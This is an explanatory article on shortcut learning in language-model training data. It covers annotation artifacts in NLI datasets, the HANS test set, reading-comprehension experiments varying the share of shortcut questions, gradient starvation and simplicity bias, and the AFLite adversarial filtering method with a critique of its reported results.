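# Removing shortcuts from language training data: filtering examples and redesigning training

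## What a shortcut in training data is

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue or trick that gives the right answer on most training examples without the skill the task's designers intended. Language models readily learn shortcuts because their training text contains so many. A model that relies on one can score well on a standard test but fail on ordinary variations of the same problem. Researchers have tried removing or rewriting the examples that contain the cue, and changing the training procedure so that the cue no longer helps.

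In a reading-comprehension task, a model must pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. Suppose the question is "When did Luther graduate?" and the passage says "He received his master's degree in 1506." The designers want the model to recognise that receiving a degree and graduating are the same event. But 1506 is the only date in the passage, so a model that has learned only that "when" calls for a date will also answer correctly. If an earlier sentence said that Luther entered the University of Erfurt in 1501, this shortcut would no longer single out an answer. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) edited an existing question set to build thousands of such pairs, with one version that allows the shortcut and one that doesn't. They also give an unedited example, a question about when *Scholastic* magazine first came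 out, with a passage whose only time expression is "September 1876".

The one-date passage and its question form a shortcut example, a training example that a shortcut answers correctly. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) defines a rule for each shortcut that splits a dataset into the examples the shortcut solves and the examples it does not. For the date trick, software that recognises names, dates and places counts the candidates in the passage. If two or more have the same type as the answer, the example is classed as one the shortcut does not solve. The label always depends on the particular shortcut. "Pick the date" does not solve the two-date passage about Luther, but "pick the last date" would.

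An artifact is a statistical link between a simple feature of the input and the correct label. The link comes from how people built the dataset rather than from the world.

Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts, because it usually splits one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set. The test is then in-distribution, so any cue that works in training also works in the test. An out-of-distribution test uses data in which the training cues no longer hold. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing when the positions varied, because it had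 learned to use location, where a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons are smaller. All three rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in the data indicated which one the network was meant to learn.

### How training works

A classifier learns from pairs of an input *x* and a label *y*. For each input it computes a score for every possible label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss on the example is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows as the probability falls toward zero. The training program averages the loss over a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly), moves every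 parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A next-token predictor, the type of model behind today's chatbots, trains in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. At each position, the input is all the previous tokens (words or pieces of words) and the label is the next token. The loss on a text is therefore the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over its positions.

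Neither average depends on how the model reached its answer. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a cue that points to the right one in 95 examples out of 100. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A model that knows only the cue, and gives the label it indicates a probability of 95%, lowers the loss to about 0.20. More than two thirds of the possible improvement is therefore available without the skill, and only the five examples in 100 where the cue is wrong reward learning it. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that minimising average loss favours a cue that correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the skill. Models also tend to learn the easy cue first, which makes the problem worse.

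### Natural language inference and models that see half the question

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers liked the task because it seemed hard to do without understanding both sentences.

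Two datasets dominate this research. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true caption. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method for MultiNLI, or MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test sets.

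In both datasets, a paid worker wrote the hypothesis with the label already in mind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how well the hypothesis's wording predicts the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the label should be nearly impossible to predict. The classifier got 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MNLI, it got 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on unseen genres, against about 35% for the most common label.

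Workers who needed a false caption often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true caption they used a vaguer word, such as "animal" or "outdoors". Both words are among the strongest signals of entailment, and they may come directly from the example in the instructions. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into the examples that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and tested three full NLI models trained on both sentences. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of that gap may reflect examples that are difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts, but this probably doesn't explain all 20 points.

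Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI's development set. It also beat the best published result of any system on one dataset, which was built automatically from notes on the roles that people and things play in events. Many of that dataset's hypotheses have the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge without a premise. A hypothesis-only score therefore reflects both artifacts and knowledge of the world.

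Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI reached 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote.

### HANS

Those results show that a shortcut exists in the data, but not whether a model that sees both sentences uses one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set to check this, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS targets three shortcuts that involve the premise, all versions of "many shared words means entailment". For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five in which it gives the right answer and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They then tested four models trained on MNLI.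 The strongest was BERT, a Google network that had already trained on a large body of general text, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

| Shortcut | The premise supposedly entails… | A pair on which it fails | BERT where the shortcut works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
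| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every cell. The other three models did worse than BERT on most of the failing cases. Human volunteers found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was similar whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%).

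McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

A low HANS score probably overstates how much a model relies on the shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on two sets of pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from MNLI's own development set but 56.2% on HANS. The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so a model can fail on them because the grammar is unfamiliar. For the same reason, a gain on HANS may partly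 reflect better handling of grammar.

### Three meanings of "spurious correlation"

Papers on this subject usually call the offending link between cue and label a spurious correlation, and they do not all mean the same thing. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, separate three uses:

- There is no real reason for the link. "Cat" goes with contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.
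- The link does not generalise: it holds in this data and breaks in other contexts, whatever its cause.
- Any link between a single word and a label counts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take this position for complex language tasks. In a clean dataset, on their view, every label would be equally likely given any one word.

"Cat" is spurious under all three meanings. The word "not", as a sign of contradiction, is harder to classify. Under the first meaning it seems mostly legitimate, because negating a sentence is the most direct way to contradict it, although crowd workers in a hurry also overused it. Under the second meaning it is spurious. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, notes that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. Under the third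 meaning "not" is spurious by definition, as is every other informative word.

The choice matters because it determines what a remedy should aim for. Joshi and colleagues distinguish features that are necessary for a label from features that are sufficient for it. A feature is necessary to the degree that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the degree that adding it would produce the label. The director's name in a film review is neither, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, the premise might be "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". If "not" is blanked out, a reader can't tell what the label is, so a model that ignored the word would be worse at the task. When Joshi and colleagues removed features of this kind from a model's internal representation,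 its performance dropped significantly.

This counts heavily against using the third meaning to decide what to delete. Statistics alone cannot distinguish "cat" from "not", and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) similarly concludes that it takes knowledge of the subject to say which correlations are a real threat.

### Two families of remedy, and how to judge them

One can intervene in the training process described above by changing either the data or what the model does with it. For the Luther question, changing the data means deleting the one-date passage (filtering), adding two-date passages until "the only date" stops predicting the answer (balancing), or rewriting the passage to include a second date. To change what the model does with the data, one can give the easy example less weight in the average loss, hide part of the input, drop some tokens from the loss, or alter the network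 itself.

Any remedy should raise out-of-distribution accuracy, and a filtered training set should be compared with a random subset of the same size, because deleting data changes both which examples remain and how many there are. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used an automatic filter to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and also trained the same model on 182,000 pairs picked at random. On the lexical-overlap cases in HANS where the shortcut fails, accuracy was 88.4% with the full set, 56.6% with the random subset and 94.1% with the filtered set. The filtered set therefore gained 5.7 points over the full set and 37.5 over the random subset. On a set of diagnostic questions that need world knowledge, the filtered set also beat the full set, by 53.9% to 51.8%, but the random subset reached 56.4%, so that gain is not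 evidence that the filter chose better examples.

A remedy should also preserve most of a model's in-distribution accuracy. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size. BERT then scored almost perfectly on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MNLI accuracy of a simpler model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Some loss isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a model that gives up a shortcut should lose the accuracy that the shortcut provided. A large loss suggests that the remedy also removed useful material.

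People most easily overlook the requirement that no new shortcut replace the old one. Gururangan and colleagues recognized early that deleting every contradiction containing the word "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, where it would predict the absence of contradiction. McCoy and colleagues encountered this problem in an experiment where their added examples included many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did. Before the change, BERT had correctly judged essentially all pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Afterwards it got none of them right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

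## How the share of shortcut questions affects a reading-comprehension model

The more training examples a shortcut solves, the more a model should rely on it. Lai and colleagues wanted to measure this in reading comprehension, which meant varying the number of shortcut questions while holding the topics, vocabulary and dataset size steady. No existing dataset recorded which of its questions had a shortcut, so they built their own pairs, with a shortcut version and a challenging version of each question. A year later, *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) still listed the lack of public challenge sets as a main concern for the field.

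### Building the paired questions

Lai and colleagues built their data from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The intended skill was recognising a paraphrase. They produced paraphrases by back-translation, using software to translate sentences from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

One dataset, QWM-Para, targets question-word matching, which is the date trick from the Luther example extended to people and places. The construction went as follows:

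1. Keep questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", unless the answer sentence contains a second candidate of the right type.
2. Paraphrase the question. Discard it if more than 25% of its words, leaving out common ones such as "the", still appear in the answer sentence.
3. For the challenging version, leave the passage alone. For the shortcut version, delete every sentence that has another candidate but not the answer.

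In their example, the passage describes Beyoncé as the most powerful female musician and also mentions someone named Lisa. The back-translated question asks who was "named the most influential music girl". To choose between the two names, a model has to recognize that the two descriptions mean the same thing. If the sentence about Lisa is removed, Beyoncé is the only person left, and the word "who" is enough to identify her as the answer.

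The other dataset, SpM-Para, targets simple matching, or finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Lai and colleagues kept only questions with at least 75% of their words in the answer sentence, and paraphrased that sentence instead of the question. They discarded the pair if the answer phrase disappeared in translation or the overlap stayed above 25%. In the challenging version, the paraphrase replaces the original sentence. The shortcut version contains both, so a model can either match words or recognise the paraphrase. They also shuffled the sentences in both versions, because two neighbouring answer sentences would have been a new cue.

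QWM-Para has 7,072 pairs (6,306 for training and 766 for testing) and SpM-Para has 8,514 (7,562 and 952). Lai and colleagues checked 20 pairs from each training set by hand, which gave them 40 shortcut questions and 40 challenging ones. The shortcut worked on 36 of the shortcut questions. Four of the challenging questions were unanswerable because of bad paraphrases, and 30 of the other 36 required paraphrasing. About one in six answerable challenging questions was therefore easier than labeled, which probably makes the measured effects somewhat too small.

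### What happened as the share rose

Lai and colleagues trained BERT, with 110 million parameters, and BiDAF, an older network with 5 million. They raised the share of shortcut questions in the training set from 0% to 90% in ten-point steps and ran each setting five times. They scored the models using F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, here from 0 to 100.

BiDAF scored 69 on the challenging test questions in QWM-Para after training only on challenging questions, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were shortcut questions. Its score on shortcut test questions barely changed. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse at challenging questions as the share of shortcut questions in training rose, and the trend was the same on SpM-Para. In the Luther example, BiDAF linked "graduate" to "received his master's degree" when all its training questions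 were challenging, but failed to once more than 70% were shortcut questions.

Lai and colleagues noticed a flaw in QWM-Para. Even models trained only on challenging questions did much better on the shortcut test. Guessing alone produces a gap, because a model that picks a date at random is always right on a shortcut passage with one date but right only half the time on a challenging passage with two. Lai and colleagues therefore made a variant that replaces the people, times and places in the challenging passages with others chosen at random. "Beyoncé" might become "America", for example, so "who" no longer narrows the choice. On this variant, both models scored about the same on the two tests after training only on challenging questions. Raising the share of shortcut questions in training still widened the gap.

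Even in the variant, the training set stays the same size, so each shortcut question replaces the challenging version of the same question. At 90% shortcuts, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions in QWM-Para still require paraphrasing. The fall from 69 to 55 could come from the shortcuts or from the shortage of questions that teach the skill. Training on those 630 alone would separate the two explanations, but Lai and colleagues do not report such a run.

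More recent evidence suggests that shortcut data can itself do harm. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes training language models on a shortcut-prone dataset about what people know and believe. A model with 3 billion parameters rose from 49.5% to over 93% on that dataset but fell from 38.5% to below 33% on a different test of the same ability. If the data had merely lacked useful examples, the second score would not have fallen. However, narrow training of any kind can have this effect, so the shortcuts may not be the only cause.

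### Why the cue might win

Lai and colleagues propose that the model learns the shortcut cue first because it is easy to learn, and that the few remaining errors then produce too little gradient for the model to learn the harder skill.

To compare how easily BERT learns the two kinds of question, they trained it on 1,000 questions that were either all shortcut or all challenging, and measured how quickly it fitted them. On QWM-Para, it reached a training F1 of 90 after 250 steps on the shortcut versions and 350 on the challenging ones. They also masked some of the units in BERT's last hidden layer and trained for 400 steps. BERT needed 96 unmasked units to reach an F1 of 91 on the shortcut versions and 384 on the challenging ones. They interpret this as a difference in the number of parameters required, but that is a loose interpretation because the layers below keep all their parameters.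 The full model had also only just learned the challenging questions by 400 steps, so part of the difference may come from learning speed.

When the training set contained both kinds of question, BiDAF learned to answer the shortcut questions first. Its score on them rose quickly over the first 300 steps, well ahead of its score on challenging questions. With 10% shortcuts in training, the gap peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24 as the challenging score climbed past 60. With 90% shortcuts, the challenging score stayed roughly flat for the next 800 steps while the shortcut score held at about 85. The pattern was less consistent in the other settings. Across both models and both datasets, the gap narrowed after its peak in three of the four settings with 10% shortcuts and in one of the four with 90%.

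The data supports the claims that the cue takes fewer resources to learn and that the model learns it first. Lai and colleagues did not measure any gradients, so their claim about gradients is an inference, and they call it a guess.

Under the cross-entropy loss, an example contributes to the model's update in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Suppose 90 passages contain one date and 10 contain two, and *p* starts at 0.5 for all of them. The one-date passages contribute 45 and the two-date passages contribute 5. Once the model has learned to pick a date, *p* might be 0.99 for the one-date passages and still 0.5 for the others. The one-date passages then contribute only 0.9, while the two-date passages still contribute 5.

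The total gradient has shrunk by almost 90%, but most of what remains now comes from the unsolved questions. Both models also trained with versions of Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so a small total doesn't necessarily mean small steps. The bigger problem is that the model no longer learns paraphrasing from the 90 one-date passages, although it could have, because the skill works on them too.

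### When a perfect but harder feature is available

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features leave little gradient for rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. In their simplest demonstration, a network separated two groups of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used one coordinate and ignored the other. Longer training, other optimisers and other architectures did not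 restore the curved boundary.

A model can prefer an easy feature even when it is less accurate than harder ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple functions. It treated a feature as simpler if classifying with it required a boundary with fewer straight pieces. One dataset had a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features that each allowed 100%. Networks trained on only the complex features learned them perfectly. When the simple feature was added, the networks relied on it alone and got about 95% accuracy on new data.

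Shah and colleagues found the same with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photo of a car or truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicle half.

Simplicity bias supports the first two steps of the explanation but does not explain why a network fails to learn the perfect feature later. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* and offer a different account. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with three kinds of input: a feature that always gave the right label, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but had values ten times as large, and 298 columns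 of random noise. The model got every training example right but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

The training loss was almost zero, so the model had fitted every example. It used the shortcut for most of them and in effect memorised the rest by using their noise. Puli and colleagues attribute this to a known property of gradient descent on cross-entropy. When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent moves it toward the solution that does so with the smallest weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, and the model can use noise to fit a few exceptions. The networks in Shah and colleagues' 95% experiment seem to have done something similar, since their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%.

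This changes the last step of the explanation. The leftover errors may produce plenty of gradient, which trains the model to memorise. Lai and colleagues report only test scores for the mixed training sets, so their results fit either version. Memorising is perhaps a better explanation for BiDAF, which made 15 passes through the data, than for BERT, which made three.

For language models, the best evidence concerns how easy each feature is to extract. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) built 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In each, a grammatical rule determined the label, and a cue, such as "often" at the start of the sentence, went with the grammatical label. They measured how easily a model could detect the rule and the cue, then added counterexamples in which the cue appeared in ungrammatical sentences.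 The harder the rule was to detect relative to the cue, the more counterexamples the model needed before it followed the rule. The correlation between the rule's relative ease of detection and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the rule was easier to detect than the cue, the models learned it without counterexamples.

How much a model relies on a cue depends on how easy the cue is to learn compared with the skill, not just on how common it is, and pretraining can change the relative difficulty. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained with rewards.

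Evidence on what happens late in training is mixed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks that learned a digit's colour first and its shape later, until shape dominated. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that for some data in which the label depends on a combination of features, simplicity bias grows stronger during training. A network may also learn the harder feature without using it. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work in which retraining only the final layer, on data like the test data, was enough to recover that feature.

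### Two remedies that the experiments did not test

Lai and colleagues varied the share of shortcut questions in a synthetic dataset. They did not filter a natural dataset or change a model's architecture, and they recommend neither. The choice between cleaning the data and redesigning the training comes from a commentator, Anderson, who inferred it from their results in 2021.

Shinoda and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with natural questions. They kept the training set at 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied how many of them a given shortcut failed to solve. When the shortcut was looking in the first sentence, BERT did equally well on questions the shortcut solved and questions it didn't, once the shortcut failed on 70% of the training set. When the shortcut was word matching or picking the only candidate of the right type, BERT did better on the questions the shortcut solved at almost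 every mix. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix is not enough for these two shortcuts. But a passage with only one candidate is easier for any reader, so some of the gap might remain even if a model stopped using that shortcut.

Both experiments replaced shortcut questions with harder ones, whereas filtering only removes questions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of why this difference could matter. They treat training as a search for the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits to describe the rule and the bits to correct its predictions on each training example. On a small dataset, a simple shortcut needs fewer bits than a complex skill. This reverses once there are enough examples that correcting the shortcut's errors takes more bits than the skill's longer description adds. Marty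 and colleagues used this theory to predict how much data image networks would need before they switched from relying on a digit's colour to relying on its shape. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976 across all their tests, including some with a different cue.

If a dataset has 10,000 examples, two equally common labels and a cue that is right 90% of the time, a rule based on the cue needs about 0.47 more bits per example to encode the labels than a model that has mastered the skill, or 4,700 bits in total. Deleting shortcut examples until the cue is right only half the time leaves 2,000 examples. Guessing takes one bit per example, so learning the skill now saves only 2,000 bits. The cue no longer helps, but the model also gains less from learning the skill and might learn neither. Pretraining should reduce this problem because, as Marty and colleagues note, it makes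 complex rules easier to learn.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a training method called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the model's output scores. The model then gains little from growing more confident on examples it can already solve with the cue. Puli and colleagues tested the method on online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups falsely predict toxicity. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group of comments rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. A method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes did equally well, but the settings for both methods were chosen using comments with known group labels. Without those labels, spectral decoupling still reached 67.8%, while the two-model method fell to 53.4%, below the 60.7% of ordinary training.

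## Deleting the examples a simple classifier can predict

Shinoda and colleagues could write rules for which examples to delete because they already knew which shortcuts to look for. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", is meant to remove examples with shortcuts that nobody has identified. It deletes the examples whose labels a simple classifier can predict reliably, on the assumption that the classifier must have used a shortcut.

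Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed the AFLite filter for *WINOGRANDE*, a dataset of common-sense questions. They modelled the questions on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." A model has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, and changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in near-identical pairs, and 53,000 of them passed a check by three other workers. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of these to prepare the filter, which then cut the other 47,000 to 12,282. Le Bras and colleagues later gave the method a theoretical basis and tried it on NLI and images.

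### How AFLite works

1. Fine-tune a large pretrained network on a small random part of the data, and set that part aside. For SNLI, the network was RoBERTa-large and the part was 10%.
2. Run the network once on every other example and store the output of its last hidden layer. This list of numbers is the example's embedding, and it stays fixed from here on.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding, on the training part. Record its predictions on the held-out part. Do this for 64 different splits.
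4. Give each example a predictability score, the fraction of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number *k*, as long as they score at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the examples that remain. Stop when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

On WinoGrande, each classifier trained on 10,000 examples and each round deleted up to 500. On SNLI, the figures were 50,000 and 10,000. The method is "lightweight" because it trains linear classifiers on stored embeddings, which is quick, whereas an earlier form of adversarial filtering retrained a whole network in every round.

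Here is one round with invented scores. The premise is "A boy kicks a ball in the park", *k* is 2, and the five pairs represent a much larger dataset.

| Hypothesis | Label | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy is asleep. | contradiction | 0.97 | deleted |
| A person is outdoors. | entailment | 0.90 | deleted |
| The boy is in bed. | contradiction | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The boy wants to join a team. | neutral | 0.55 | 0.50 |
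| The ball is moving. | entailment | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Three pairs reach the threshold in round 1, and AFLite deletes the top two. Those pairs, both about sleeping, had taught the classifiers that a hypothesis about sleep or bed means contradiction. After retraining without them, the classifiers predict the label of the "in bed" pair less well. No pair now reaches 0.75, so the process stops. A filter that deleted everything above the threshold at once would also have removed the "in bed" pair, even though it was predictable only because of the other two.

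The procedure approximates a precise objective. Let *D* be the dataset, *S* the subset to keep and Φ the embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues define the representation bias *R*(Φ, *S*) as the accuracy one should expect from a simple classifier that trains on a random part of *S* and predicts the rest. They want the subset with the lowest bias that still has at least *n* examples:

min *R*(Φ, *S*) over all *S* ⊂ *D* with |*S*| ≥ *n*

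Solving this exactly would mean comparing far too many subsets. But *R* is also the average of the predictability scores in *S*, so deleting the examples with the highest scores should lower it. In the table, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The result is only an approximation because each deletion changes the remaining scores, and AFLite does not calculate those changes in advance.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data, with points in concentric rings that no straight line can separate. They gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed the class. In the version with the widest gap between the rings, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% afterwards, which is about chance. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite works well here because the linear classifier can use the extra feature but can't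 learn the rings.

### Training on a third of SNLI

The earlier SNLI comparison used AFLite as the automatic filter. It trained RoBERTa-large on the full set, on the 182,000 pairs that AFLite kept, or on 182,000 pairs chosen at random. The table adds average accuracies over five runs, in per cent, for more tests from outside SNLI.

| Test | Full set | Random third | AFLite third |
|---|---|---|---|
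| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Stress test, semantics | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, typing errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

The gains on HANS are large in either comparison, but two of the three filtered scores are still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The filtered scores also vary a lot between runs. Their standard deviation on the constituent cases was 15 points, nearly as large as the gain over training on the full set.

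These HANS figures cover only the pairs where the shortcut fails and the correct answer is "not entailment". A model that had only become less likely to answer "entailment" would score better on all of them. This may have happened, because AFLite left many more neutral pairs than contradictions, and HANS counts both labels as "not entailment". Scores on the other half of HANS, where entailment is correct, would show how much of the gain is real.

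On the other tests, filtering made little difference. The model trained on the filtered set scored about a point higher on logic and on word meaning than the model trained on the full set, but 2.7 points lower on questions about who did what to whom and 1.5 points lower when the text contained irrelevant distractions. So training on a third of the data worked roughly as well as training on all of it, which is useful but a much weaker result than the one on HANS.

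Le Bras and colleagues also used Adversarial NLI, a dataset in which people wrote hypotheses to fool existing models over three rounds. They took models trained on SNLI and trained them further on each round. The model that started from the filtered set scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8% on the three rounds, and the one that started from the full set scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1%. The comparison didn't include a model that started from a random subset. Each model was also run only once, so the gains of 0.8 and 2.7 points in the second and third rounds may be noise.

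Comparing against a random set of the same size matters even more for images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, to 40% of its size and tested networks on photos chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Their strongest network scored 10.4% after training on the filtered set, 8.5% after training on a random set of the same size, and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. AFLite's selection was better than a random one, but deleting 60% of the data lowered the score far more than the better selection raised it.

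### Why accuracy fell from 92% to 62%

AFLite's best-known result is that RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original SNLI to 62.6% on a filtered version. Le Bras and colleagues made this version by filtering the training and development sets in the same way, using a stricter setting that left 92,000 training pairs. They interpret the drop as evidence that artifacts had inflated the earlier score.

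The smaller training set explains little of the fall in RoBERTa's score, because the model still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. That control used the original development set, so it doesn't show how changing the test affected the score.

Filtering the test would have lowered the score even if SNLI had contained no shortcuts. Suppose a model answers 926 of 1,000 sound questions correctly, and a filter deletes the 800 that similar models answer most reliably. If the model had answered all 800 correctly, it gets 126 of the remaining 200 right. Its accuracy drops to 63% because the filter kept the questions that are hard for the model. The same selection explains why repeated filtering seems so effective. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the most predictable examples in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a set of the same size. This shows that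 repetition makes the remaining data harder for RoBERTa, but not that it makes the data better to learn from.

The hypothesis-only scores are better evidence that AFLite removed artifacts. Without seeing the premise, RoBERTa scored 72.0% on the original data and 48.5% on the filtered data. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. People who read both sentences have little need for artifacts, so the filter must also have removed many pairs that were easy without them, or kept many with doubtful labels. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed genuinely easy examples.

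Sakaguchi and colleagues deliberately built WinoGrande to be a harder test. People scored 94% on it, while the best model at the time scored 79.1%. People probably scored so high because an earlier check by three workers had already removed most of the bad questions.

### Whether easy examples are shortcut examples

AFLite treats an example as suspicious if a linear classifier can predict it. In the test with the rings, the classifier received only the raw coordinates and the added feature, so it could not have learned the shape. For SNLI, it receives embeddings from the last hidden layer of a RoBERTa already trained on the task. RoBERTa has done nearly all its computation by that layer, and its own output step is also simple, so the classifier can use whatever RoBERTa has learned about entailment, including any real skill.

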